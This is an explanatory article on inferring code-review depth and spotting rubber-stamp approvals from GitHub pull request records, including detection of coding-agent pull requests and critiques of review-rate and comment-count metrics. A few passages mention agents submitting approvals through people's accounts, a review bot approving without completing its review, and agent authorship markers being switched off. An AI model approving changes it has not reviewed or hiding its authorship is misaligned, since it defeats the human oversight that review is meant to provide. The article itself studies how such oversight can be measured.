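# Measuring review depth and detecting rubber-stamp approvals in pull request data

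## What a pull request records about its review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. On GitHub, the most common platform for hosting code, this happens in a pull request, which is a set of changes that an author proposes to merge into a shared codebase. A reviewer reads the diff, the lines that the pull request adds, changes or removes, and then approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. Many teams enforce review with a merge gate, a set of platform rules that block the merge until, for example, one other person has approved and the automated tests have passed.

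GitHub records every approval of a pull request. Researchers mine these records to study review at scale, and companies present them to auditors as evidence that a second person checked each change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this practice at a financial software startup. Both groups usually want to know the review depth, which is how thoroughly the reviewer examined the change. GitHub doesn't store this, so they have to infer it from data such as how long an approval took or how many comments came with it. The inference has become harder now that AI agents write many of the changes and sometimes submit the approvals.

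### From opening to merge

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop, with the account mara-w, fixes a bug that charges customers twice when their connection drops. Her colleague jonas-p reviews the fix.

| Time | What happens | What GitHub stores |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | mara-w opens the pull request as a draft | Author account and its type, title, description, creation time, draft flag, two commits (saved sets of changes) |
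| 10:05 | mara-w marks it ready for review | The event and its time; the diff now has 162 changed lines, 140 added and 22 removed |
| 10:06 | mara-w asks jonas-p for a review | Both accounts and the time |
| 10:14 | The automated tests finish | The commit they ran on, start and finish times, result |
| 13:40 | jonas-p requests changes | A review event with account, state, summary text, commit and time; two inline comments, each with its file and place in the diff |
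| 14:55 | mara-w adds six lines in a third commit | The commit's identifier, author and message |
| 15:02 | mara-w writes that she has fixed both points | A general comment with account, text and time |
| 15:05 | The tests pass on the third commit | A second test record |
| 15:20 | jonas-p approves and writes nothing | A review event with state "approved", no text, the third commit and the time |
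| 15:24 | mara-w merges | The merging account, the time and the merged commit |

The rows at 13:40 and 15:20 are review events, each recording one submitted review. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines three decisions a reviewer can choose from: a comment gives general feedback without a verdict, an approval signals that the changes are ready to merge, and a request for changes flags something the author should address first. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a reviewer must supply text with a comment or a request for changes but can approve without writing anything.

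A review can also be "pending" or "dismissed". A pending review is a draft that the reviewer has not submitted, so it has no submission time. A dismissed review is one that somebody later set aside, for instance because the code changed after the approval. Nobody can delete a submitted review, but dismissal replaces its state, so a count of approvals by current state misses the dismissed ones. The earlier state is recorded in a separate dismissal event on the pull request's timeline, which GitHub's *Issue event types* documents.

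The commit identifier in a review event records which revision the reviewer was looking at. If mara-w had pushed a fourth commit at 15:22, the approval would still point to the third, and a comparison with the merged commit would show that some code was added after the last review. Manji built an automatic check on this identifier. For every merge, it looks for an approval of the final revision from an account other than the author's, and for a test run on that revision that started and finished successfully before the merge. The startup's real records look much like the invented one. In a typical case, a pull request of 922 changed lines was approved on its final revision and merged 0.7 minutes after the required test run passed on that revision.

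### What the record leaves out

GitHub has several dozen types of timeline event, including ones for renaming a pull request, adding a label and subscribing to notifications, but none for opening or reading the diff. The approval came 25 minutes after the third commit, and the record would be the same whether jonas-p spent all of that time on the code or only twenty seconds.

The record would also be the same whether or not he understood what he read. He may have discussed the change elsewhere, too. If he and the author had sat down together at 15:05 and gone through the fix line by line, the platform would still show only an approval without text.

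Finally, a review event identifies the login that submitted it, but not necessarily the person who decided. Manji went through each step of a change at the startup and asked which source could establish it. No source established what any person had read, or who had decided to accept a change when an agent submitted the approval through a person's account. An approval from an openly automated reviewer may also have no finished review behind it. CodeRabbit's *Request changes workflow* describes a command that lets a user have the commercial review bot approve a pull request even though it has not completed a review of the latest commit.

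### Rubber stamps and things that resemble them

A rubber-stamp approval is one that a reviewer gives without examining the change enough to judge it. Applying this definition requires deciding how much examination is enough and knowing how much the reviewer did, which the pull request doesn't record. It therefore helps to distinguish rubber-stamp approvals from three situations that people often confuse with them.

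A pull request merged without review has no approval event, so it can be found by checking whether one exists. It is not a rubber stamp, which is an approval given without meaningful review.

In a self-approval, the author and the approver are the same person. Comparing account names detects this only if each person uses one account. If a developer has an agent open a pull request under its own bot account and then approves it, the record shows two accounts, though only one person was involved. Studies differ on whether the person who started the agent counts as the author, and therefore on whether the approval counts as independent review. Self-approval is distinct from self-merging. In the example, mara-w merged her own change, which is ordinary practice once a colleague has approved it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the same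 account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, against 57.6% of merged human ones. The paper reasonably identifies this as a risk to independent oversight, but these percentages don't measure how many changes escaped review.

A rubber stamp is hardest to distinguish from a quick, competent approval of a simple change, because both leave a fast approval with no text. If mara-w had corrected a misspelt word on a button, ten seconds would have been enough to review it, but a ten-second approval of the double-charging fix would have been a rubber stamp. The size of the diff helps to separate the two cases, though not reliably, since a one-line change to a payment timeout can take an hour to think through and a thousand lines of machine-generated configuration may need hardly any reading.

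Anyone who measures review depth from these records is therefore using a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for something nobody recorded. Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its user wants to measure, is separate from accuracy. The first of jonas-p's two review events has two comments and the second has none. Those counts are correct, but they don't show that he looked less carefully the second time, because he may have found nothing left to object to.

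*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review AI-generated pull requests, classifies all pull requests without comments as not reviewed. It acknowledges that some may have received a silent approval, an approval with no written comment, but holds that nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. That seems only partly right. An approval event exists whether or not it has text, so the data can separate a silent approval from no review at all. The data cannot show whether a silent approver read the code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) uses the presence of a review and the time to the first one as signs of reviewer engagement, and cautions that such traces may not capture a reviewer's intent or the quality of the exchange.

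### Finding the agents

Older bots such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside libraries a project uses, have opened pull requests for years, responding to fixed triggers with narrow, templated changes. Coding agents work differently. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal, with access to tools. The program sends the model a task description. If the model's reply calls for a tool, such as a file search or a test run, the program runs it (sometimes after asking the user for permission), adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The resulting change can be anything from a small bug fix to an entire feature, and the agent may commit it and open the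 pull request itself.

An agent pull request is one whose code an agent wrote wholly or mostly, whichever account opened it. The account alone doesn't always identify one. Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own bot accounts, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. For those three, researchers look for other traces of the agent: a branch name that starts with "codex/", a sentence in the description, or a commit trailer, which is a line at the end of a commit message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

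Developers can switch these traces off. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that Claude Code has a setting that removes its marks from commits and that Codex users can change the branch prefix. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests in a widely used "human" comparison set contain explicit agent identifiers, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found visible signs of AI authorship in 5.5% of a sample without agent labels. Both figures are lower bounds on how much agent work researchers miss, because they count only pull requests with visible traces.

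Two projects with other evidence of agent work suggest a much larger gap. Language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits in the mathematics project behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), but only 28.4% of the commits have an agent marker. At Manji's startup, 229 merged pull requests had a marker, and another 428 without one came from an account that agents mostly operated. Manji could check 342 of those 428 against saved session logs and confirmed that an agent had opened 330. Markers would have found only about a third of the agent work in each project, though both projects relied on agents far more than most do.

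Any single kind of trace also gives a skewed sample. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several detection methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in one snapshot of public code. Searching by bot account alone recovers 3.3% of them.

A branch prefix can also wrongly mark a pull request as an agent's. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) never accepts a prefix as sufficient evidence, because users control branch names and false matches are common. It relies instead on text signatures and vendor-controlled accounts, and identifies 2,830,284 agent pull requests. It also identifies twelve agents that act as reviewers, so a count of review comments may include some written by software. *AgenTag* (2026) tries to detect undisclosed AI authorship without markers, using the text of a pull request, and reaches a balanced F1 score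 of 0.85 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

Mislabelling in both directions tends to shrink any measured difference between agent and human pull requests. However, an unmarked agent pull request may get the same review as a human one, because a reviewer who does not know that an agent wrote the code has no reason to treat it differently.

### The AIDev dataset

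Much of the research on how people review agent pull requests uses one dataset, AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests, collected up to 22 June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the current version, which extends the cutoff to 1 August 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Detailed records exist for 33,596 of them, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). These records include 28,875 review events, 19,450 inline comments and 39,122 general comments, along with commits and timelines. The earliest pull requests in this subset date from 24 December 2024.

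The next table gives the search signals from the 2025 paper, the full counts from Khosravani and Mockus, and the counts for the detailed subset from Yoshioka and colleagues.

| Agent | Search signal | All pull requests | Detailed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch prefix "codex/" | 814,522 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch prefix "copilot/" and account name | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | Branch prefix "cursor/" | 32,941 | 1,541 |
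| Devin | Bot account | 29,744 | 4,827 |
| Claude Code | Text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 459 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the agent pull requests in AIDev and 65% of those in its detailed subset, so an average over either mostly describes Codex. If the current version kept the original search rules, about nine in ten of its entries were also identified as agent work by branch name alone. Claude Code barely appears, partly because, as Robbes and colleagues point out, its workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, two months after the collection ended. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that AIDev misses 79% of the repositories where commits show Claude Code was used during the same period. A release in May 2026 added tables but no newer agent pull requests, so studies published in late 2026 may still describe the agents and habits of mid-2025.

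The detailed subset covers fairly popular open-source projects, and *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) warns against extending findings from it to private or legacy code. Repositories that ban AI pull requests are necessarily absent. According to Nachuma and Zibran, the dataset also doesn't distinguish agents that worked alone from those that a developer steered closely. A developer who has already read the code while steering might well need less time to review it afterwards. AIDev includes 6,618 human pull requests for comparison, but the November 2025 version lacked their reviews, comments and commits, so Yoshioka and colleagues downloaded those records from GitHub.

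## Time to approval compared with the size of the change

GitHub stores a time for almost every step of a pull request, so the easiest proxy for review depth is the time to approval relative to the size of the change. Someone who approves a thousand lines after one minute probably didn't read them. But most approvals take much longer, and reading usually accounts for little of that time.

### Where the hours go

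After an author asks for a review, the pull request waits until a reviewer gets to it. The reviewer reads the diff, and the author may revise the code, which starts another round of waiting and reading. The merge may also be delayed after the approval.

In the double-charging example, mara-w marked the pull request ready at 10:05 and jonas-p responded at 13:40. Those 215 minutes include both the wait and his first reading, and the record doesn't show when he started reading. mara-w pushed her third commit 75 minutes after his response. jonas-p approved the pull request 25 minutes later, an interval that again includes both waiting and reading, and it was merged four minutes after that. If he read only while the pull request was waiting for him, he spent at most 240 minutes reading it, and may have spent only five.

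The common metrics measure different parts of this timeline. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines time to first response, time to approval (which it calls time-to-accept) and time to merge. Meta tracks "Time In Review", which *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) describes as the total time a change waits on review across all its rounds. Resolution latency comes from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*.

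| Metric | Interval | In the example | Parts it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | Ready for review until another person responds | 3 h 35 min | Waiting, first reading |
| Time in review | All periods spent waiting on a reviewer | 4 h | Waiting, reading |
| Time to approval | Ready for review until approval | 5 h 15 min | Waiting, reading, author revision |
| Time to merge | Ready for review until merge | 5 h 19 min | All of these and the delay before merging |
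| Resolution latency | Creation until merge or closure | 6 h 12 min | As time to merge, plus time as a draft |

None of these measures isolates the time spent reading. Time in review comes closest because it excludes the author's revisions, but it still includes the time the pull request waited in a queue. The names aren't standard either. GitHub's Insights reports, for instance, start "time to merge" at the first commit on the branch, so it includes some of the time the author spent writing the code. Approval times are also missing from much of the older GitHub data. GitHub introduced formal reviews only in September 2016, and Kudrjavets and colleagues found that four of the 100 random projects they checked used them.

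They instead analysed 350,043 completed reviews from Gerrit and Phabricator, two other review platforms. At Mozilla, the median change had 26 lines. The median time to first response was 5.5 hours, to acceptance 14.3 hours and to merging 46.5 hours. Someone reading 200 lines an hour, the maximum that guidelines often recommend, would read 26 lines in about eight minutes, less than 1% of the median time to acceptance.

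The delay before merging depends heavily on how a project has set up its platform. By default, Gerrit merges a change automatically once a reviewer has accepted it, and in the four Gerrit datasets the median share of a review's lifetime after acceptance was 1% or less. On Phabricator, someone has to start the merge by hand, and the share ranged from 29% to 63%. Differences in merge times between two teams may therefore mostly reflect their settings.

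*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found no relationship between size and time to merge in 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, or in another 401,790 reviews on Gerrit and Phabricator. If reading took up most of the time, large changes would take longer than small ones. Queues would explain the result, since a pull request of ten lines can wait as long as one of a thousand. But reviewers who skim long diffs would produce the same pattern, so we can't infer from it how carefully anyone read.

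### Review rate and the origin of its limits

To compare reviews of different sizes, researchers divide the size by the time:

review rate = changed lines ÷ review time in hours

A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on 100 changed lines has a review rate of 200 lines per hour. The studies behind the usual limits on this rate had records of the time people spent reviewing. Pull request data contains only elapsed time, so an analyst has to divide by that instead.

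The oldest limits come from formal inspection, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. Developers study the code on their own and then meet as a group to discuss it (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014, *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*). According to Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Fagan recommended four inspectors, each preparing at about 100 lines per hour and never above 200, and a meeting that covers about 125 lines per hour and never more than 250.

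#### The Cisco study

A higher limit of 300 to 500 lines per hour comes from a study of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered version control, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. They used a web-based review tool from SmartBear, which published the study and still presents it as a customer case. The tool logged the person-hours each review took. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that there were no meetings, printed code or stopwatches.

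SmartBear's summary in CM Crossroads measures review effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell as reviewers went faster, and the summary concludes that they should go no faster than about 400 to 500 lines per hour. Above 1,000 lines per hour, it says, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. It also advises against reviewing more than 400 lines at once, although the study's own reviews averaged 1,280 lines, possibly because a few were enormous.

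*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009) covers the full chapter behind this summary. SmartBear considered the defect counts in the tool's database unreliable, so it drew 300 reviews at random and counted defects from their discussions. A defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The reviews averaged 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% found none. When reviewers read more than 450 lines per hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases.

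That last figure is less striking than it looks. A review that finds no defects is below average by definition, so at least 61% of the sample was below average regardless of speed. Density also depends on speed because it is the number of defects divided by the number of lines reviewed. The chapter reports that reviewers found around 15 defects an hour, largely regardless of other factors. At that rate, a reviewer would find 50 defects per 1,000 lines at 300 lines per hour, and 15 at 1,000 lines per hour. Density would drop below the average of 32 at roughly 470 lines per hour, very near the published limit of 450. The data are therefore compatible with a gradual decline, and give little reason to think that reviewers suddenly get worse at 450. SmartBear also didn't assign people to review at different speeds, so reviewers may have gone faster when the code had fewer defects.

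#### The classroom data

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used a better measure of effectiveness, the share of a program's defects that its review caught. Their two datasets, of 371 and 246 programs, came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers write a series of small programs and log their time and mistakes. Later steps such as compiling and testing exposed the defects that the review had missed. Slower reviews caught a larger share of defects in regression and mixed models that held developer ability and other factors constant (mixed models allow for lasting differences between individuals). Reviews at 200 lines per hour or less found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

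The difference from faster reviews was modest. In his earlier dissertation on data from the same training, Paulk reports that code reviews within the limit caught 52% to 55% of defects on average, compared with 42% to 44% for faster ones. But whether a review kept to the limit explained less than 3% of the variation in its effectiveness. He took the figure of 200 from existing guidelines to test it, and found no clear point at which performance changed. He suggested setting a rate for each person or calculating one from the cost of missed defects.

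Paulk also looked at 162 formal code inspections from an industrial project that maintained a high-reliability system. Inspections faster than the recommended 250 lines per hour caught 72% of defects and slower ones caught 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. He thinks the project's many other quality controls may have made up for weaknesses in any single inspection.

### Why the limits may not transfer

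Pull request reviews differ from the reviews in all of these settings. Fagan's inspectors met as a group to go through the code. The people in the training data reviewed programs they had just written, so they already knew what the code should do. They also reviewed before compiling, so they could catch mistakes that the compiler would have reported seconds later. On GitHub, automated tests have often finished before the reviewer starts. The reviewer is usually someone other than the author, and may have to read much of the surrounding code to understand a ten-line diff. Some of these differences would justify a higher limit and others a lower one.

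Practice is also far from the guidelines. Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 developers, and their median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines. A review of that size would take four hours at 200 lines per hour, but SmartBear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. A team that flagged every review above 200 lines per hour could flag much of its ordinary work, even if it knew the true reading times. Paulk examined a five-person industrial pilot project whose members had adopted a process built around such measurements, yet none of their inspections met the limit.

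The same limit is too lenient for very short changes. It allows 18 seconds for one line, which is not much time to review a change to a payment timeout, for example. SmartBear's chapter, as quoted by Conley, recommends spending at least five minutes on any review, even of a single line.

### What a fast approval can show

Uncertainty about the right limit matters less for extreme cases. Suppose a reviewer approves a diff of 600 changed lines four minutes after the author asks for a review. Four minutes is one-fifteenth of an hour, so the review rate is at least 600 × 15 = 9,000 lines per hour. That is 45 times a limit of 200 lines per hour, and nine times the rate at which SmartBear assumes that nobody is looking at the code.

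The words "at least" are needed because the reviewer can't have read for longer than the four minutes but may well have read for less. If they spent one minute on all 600 lines, the true rate was 36,000 lines per hour. In four minutes, they could have read 13 lines (2% of the diff) at 200 lines per hour, or 67 lines (11%) at 1,000 lines per hour, so they did not read the whole diff with any care during that interval.

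Now suppose the reviewer approves the same diff after three days. The calculated rate is 600 lines ÷ 72 hours, or about eight lines per hour, far below every limit. The reviewer may have spent three hours on the code, or may have forgotten about the pull request until a colleague complained, then approved it without opening a file. Because both are possible, a slow approval isn't evidence of a careful review.

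Elapsed time can therefore flag a suspicious review but can't show that a review was thorough. The share of approvals faster than some limit misses rubber stamps that arrive late. If a team started to penalise fast approvals, reviewers could also avoid the penalty by waiting before clicking. In his interview with Dr. Dobb's, Cohen advised against judging individuals by how fast they review. Some review tools log viewing time, which partly solves the problem of delayed approvals because it excludes the hours when nobody had the diff open.

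Kudrjavets and colleagues found that the first response to a change was less often an acceptance as changes grew, but became more often one again from about 180 lines upwards. The initial decline is what one would expect if larger changes give reviewers more to object to. They suspect that engineers review the biggest changes only lightly, but they leave this for later studies to check. Their data may understate the problem because, when cleaning it, they removed cases in which someone added a reviewer, accepted the change and merged it at the same moment.

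### False alarms

A reviewer can appear to read 9,000 lines per hour and still have reviewed the change properly, often because generated files inflate the line count. When a developer adds a library, the package manager rewrites a lock file, which lists the exact version of everything the project depends on, and this alone can change hundreds of lines. If 570 of the 600 lines are in such a file, the reviewer had 30 lines to read in four minutes, a rate of 450 per hour. Teams can reduce these false alarms by leaving generated files out of the count, provided they keep the list of those files up to date.

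Moved code inflates the count in a similar way. GitHub measures a diff by its added and deleted lines, and Kudrjavets and colleagues point out that this misstates how much code changed because it doesn't account for moves and edits. An author who moves a 300-line function to another file produces 300 deletions and 300 additions without writing anything new. An edited line also counts twice, as a deletion and an addition. A tool that recognises moved blocks can correct for moves, but GitHub's totals do not.

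In other cases the reviewer read the code before the measured interval began. jonas-p could have looked at the draft between 09:12 and 10:05, or helped to write the fix, and a developer who steered a coding agent may already know the code it wrote. The limit on reading time still holds for the measured interval, but it is little evidence about the review as a whole.

Re-approvals also cause false alarms. Some projects cancel an approval when new commits arrive, so the reviewer must approve again, often after a trivial update. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that authors updated the code after acceptance in 16% to 46% of reviews, depending on the Phabricator project. Most of these updates were meant as improvements or resolved merge conflicts. If a script divides the full diff by the time since the last commit, a reviewer who spent two hours on 600 lines and then re-approved them within 30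 seconds of a new commit looks reckless.

The review rate for jonas-p's approval depends heavily on the choice of interval. The diff had 168 changed lines by then. Dividing them by the full time to approval gives 32 lines per hour, while dividing them by the 25 minutes since the third commit gives 403. But only six lines were new since his previous review, and dividing those by the same 25 minutes gives 14 lines per hour. This last calculation fits a second review best. A script can do this by comparing the commits stored in the two review events and counting only the lines that changed between them.

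### Agent pull requests that merge within minutes

Pull requests often merge very quickly in repositories where coding agents work. In the detailed subset of AIDev, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes of creation. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those with at least one had a median time to merge of 2.2 hours.

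The overall median is therefore under six minutes, which describes the second group badly. The overall median is also unstable. Suppose that, of 100 pull requests, 55 merge after two minutes without comment and 45 merge after two hours of discussion. The median is two minutes. If the next month's split is 45 and 55, the median jumps to two hours, although neither group has become slower. A team that tracks only the overall median might conclude that its reviewers had slowed down sixtyfold. Reporting each group's size and median separately avoids this mistake.

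Pull requests in the group with a 2.2-hour median also did not necessarily get careful review, because the paper counts a review or comment from any account, including bots and the pull request's own author. It is also unclear whether comments delay merging, since a pull request that stays open longer has more time to collect them.

The paper avoids the term "decision time". A bot may have merged the pull request, or a rule may have closed an abandoned branch, and the records don't show which. Even when a person merges, they may have decided much earlier. A developer who launches an agent in their own repository may check the result on their own machine, decide to keep it, and open the pull request as a formality. The merge then follows within a minute, and the earlier check isn't recorded.

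For the same reason, 57.7% is not an estimate of rubber-stamp approvals, and it includes pull requests that merged with no approval at all. The paper's comparison with human pull requests in the same repositories gives a rough breakdown of the fastest merges. Within two minutes of creation, 14.8% of agent pull requests and 6.8% of human ones had merged. Most of the gap comes from merges with no recorded review or comment, which made up 9.6% of all agent pull requests and 2.9% of human ones. The remaining 5.2% and 3.9% had some recorded activity. Any rubber-stamp approvals would be in this group, along with pull requests where the activity was a bot comment.

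Waiting times also depend heavily on the project. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests took to resolve, even after the analysis controlled for the size of the change, the agent and other recorded attributes. A single cut-off for a whole company or dataset would therefore flag fast repositories as much as careless reviews. The paper suggests that a project compare its agent pull requests with its own human ones.

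## Counting and classifying review comments

Written comments are better evidence of reading than elapsed time is. A reviewer who objects to a particular line has probably read it. Some engineering dashboards therefore count comments and display the result as "review depth". There are several formulas for this metric, and the choice of formula can change which of two teams looks more thorough.

### Comments per pull request, per review and per line

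LinearB sells dashboards to engineering managers. Its *Review Depth Metric* defines review depth as the average number of comments a reviewer leaves per merged pull request they reviewed, counting all rounds of review. In its example, a reviewer leaves three, two and one comments in three rounds on one pull request and a single comment on another, so the review depth is (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5.

A second help page, LinearB's *Review Depth*, defines the metric as comments per review but calculates it by dividing comments by the number of pull requests submitted. According to the page, LinearB now ignores reviews without text, and this may lower an organisation's score. A drop would make sense if approvals without text had previously counted as comments. In *PR Review Depth*, the open-source tool Apache DevLake also divides comments by pull requests.

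Other measures account for the size of the change, since three comments mean something different on a one-line patch than on a thousand-line one. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, count comments per thousand changed lines. Comment density is the same measure per 100 lines, but the term isn't standard. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) uses it for comments per pull request, and counts only general discussion comments, not inline comments on the code.

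Suppose two teams at the online shop merged these pull requests last week:

| Team | Pull request | Changed lines | Reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Payments | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Payments | 3 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Payments | 4 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Search | 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Search | 2 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Search | 3 | 400 | 4 | 4 |

The three formulas give:

| Measure | Payments | Search | Higher |
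|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per pull request | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 9 ÷ 3 = 3.0 | Search |
| Comments per review | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 9 ÷ 9 = 1.0 | Payments |
| Comments per 100 changed lines | 6 ÷ 2 = 3.0 | 9 ÷ 9 = 1.0 | Payments |

Search looks twice as thorough as Payments by the first measure and a third as thorough by the last. The density also depends on how we calculate it. Payments scores 3.0 if we pool all its lines, but 3.75 if we average the densities of its pull requests (10, 0, 2 and 3).

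The SQL query on DevLake's page would return none of these numbers, because it divides the number of comments by the number of joined rows instead of the number of pull requests. Joining each pull request to its comments produces one row per comment, plus one row for each pull request that has none. The query would therefore return 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 for Payments and 9 ÷ 9 = 1.00 for Search. The result can never exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever every pull request has at least one comment. Counting distinct pull requests would fix the query.

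LinearB and DevLake both suggest raising the score by assigning more reviewers to each pull request. That may well improve the review, but it can also increase the number of comments without anyone reading more carefully. DevLake does warn that deeper review isn't always better.

### Why density falls on larger diffs

Comment density tends to be lower on large diffs. We would expect a decline even from a reviewer who reads every line with the same care, so lower density alone doesn't show that reviewers skim large diffs.

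Suppose this reviewer writes, on average, one comment about the pull request as a whole, such as a request for a clearer description, and one comment per 100 lines about the code. For a diff of L lines, the number of comments is 1 + L/100, so:

comment density = 100 × (1 + L/100) ÷ L = 1 + 100/L

The density is 3.0 for a diff of 50 lines, 1.5 for 200 lines and 1.1 for 1,000 lines. Repeated mistakes make the decline steeper, because a reviewer who finds the same mistake in twelve files will often point it out once and ask the author to fix the rest. Large diffs are also more likely to contain generated or moved code that needs few comments.

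Reviewers may also skim large diffs, but a falling comment density doesn't show whether they do. Comparing pull requests of similar size removes much of the problem. It helps less with very small ones, where a single comment changes the density a lot. In a ten-line diff, each comment raises it by 10 comments per 100 lines.

A fixed threshold has the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues found that 34.5% of human pull requests and 27.8% of agent ones had more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines. A 49-line diff passes that threshold with one comment, while a 1,000-line diff needs 21.

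In the same data, 37.9% of human pull requests and 50.2% of agent ones had no review comments at all. If all these percentages refer to the same set of pull requests, then 62.1% of the human ones and 49.8% of the agent ones had a comment. In each group, 56% of those counted as heavily discussed (34.5 ÷ 62.1 for humans and 27.8 ÷ 49.8 for agents), so the gap between the groups comes from how many pull requests received any comment.

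### What a high count can mean

A high comment count may reflect poor code, since people comment more when there is more to object to. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,581 comments on Copilot's pull requests and 3,621 on Codex's in the AIDev dataset, excluding bots and empty records. That is about 3.3 comments per pull request for Copilot and 0.17 for Codex. Reviewers were probably not twenty times as careful with Copilot. Only 43% of Copilot's pull requests were merged, compared with 82.6% of Codex's, so reviewers may have found more problems in Copilot's. The difference may also arise because the agents worked in different projects and because developers often give Copilot instructions in comments.

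Disagreement and confusion also add comments. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) found that 88% of review threads with a single comment at Microsoft were useful to the change's author, compared with 51% of longer threads. Authors often fixed a valid problem without replying, but they had to answer a mistaken objection or an unclear question.

Many other comments concern style and structure. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) classified a sample of 340 comments on accepted agent pull requests and compared core developers, roughly the most active fifth in their sample, with peripheral ones. Over half of the comments (52.8% for core developers and 59.3% for peripheral ones) concerned how easy the code would be to read and change, including naming, documentation and organisation. Functional defects accounted for 24.9%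 of core developers' comments and 18.3% of peripheral developers', and the overall mix of categories did not differ significantly between the groups. Comments about naming can save a project a lot of trouble, but a reviewer could leave several on the double-charging fix without checking whether it works.

A rising comment count is just as hard to interpret. In the open-source project vLLM, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* found that general comments per merged pull request rose from 0.87 to 3.63 while the median size of a change stayed stable. The paper suggests that more people may have joined the discussions, or that AI-written code prompted more requests for clarification. Neither explanation would mean that individual reviewers became more thorough.

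### Cleaning the comments

Before interpreting a count, an analyst has to decide which records are review comments written by people. The usual steps are below, with invented examples.

| Remove | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Empty records | jonas-p's approval without text | Losing the approval itself, if the script deletes the whole event |
| Bots | An automatic report that test coverage fell by 0.2% | Missing bots with ordinary account names |
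| Coding and review agents | "Fixed in the latest commit", written by Copilot | Missing agents that post through a person's account |
| The author's own comments | mara-w's note that she has fixed both points | Keeping comments from a developer whose agent opened the pull request |
| Acknowledgements | "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), a thumbs-up | Treating a short answer to a real question as noise |
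| Commands to an agent | "@copilot rebase this branch" | Dropping "@copilot this retry can charge the card twice" |

Filtering out bot and empty entries can remove most of the data. Watanabe and colleagues started with 94,865 comments and reviews, of which 52,123 came from bot accounts and another 13,781 were empty. That left 28,961, or 31%. Keeping the bot entries would bias comparisons between agents if bots comment more on some agents' pull requests than on others'.

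Cleaning steps can differ by question, which makes the totals easy to misread. Cynthia and colleagues collected 9,403 comments from 1,501 accepted agent pull requests. They removed comments that weren't in English, comments containing only emojis, links or acknowledgements, and conversational replies such as "see above". They also removed comments by bots and agents, which they identified using account names and lists of known bots. Finally, they dropped comments from anyone outside the 1,701 developers they were studying, which left 2,735.

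The 71% of the original comments that were removed may include useful ones, because the filtering depended partly on who wrote them. The 1,701 cover only developers who had opened a pull request before January 2025 and had worked on agent pull requests in just one repository. An experienced engineer who reviewed agent code in two repositories was excluded, however good their comments were. The one-repository rule made sense for comparing levels of experience within a project, but the paper gives only the final total, so we can't tell how much of the drop it caused.

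The same study reports a median of 3.6 comments per agent pull request for core developers and 2.0 for peripheral ones, and concludes that core developers engage more thoroughly. The paper's description of its method suggests that this comparison was made before bot comments and acknowledgements were removed to prepare the data for classification. If so, they could account for some of the difference.

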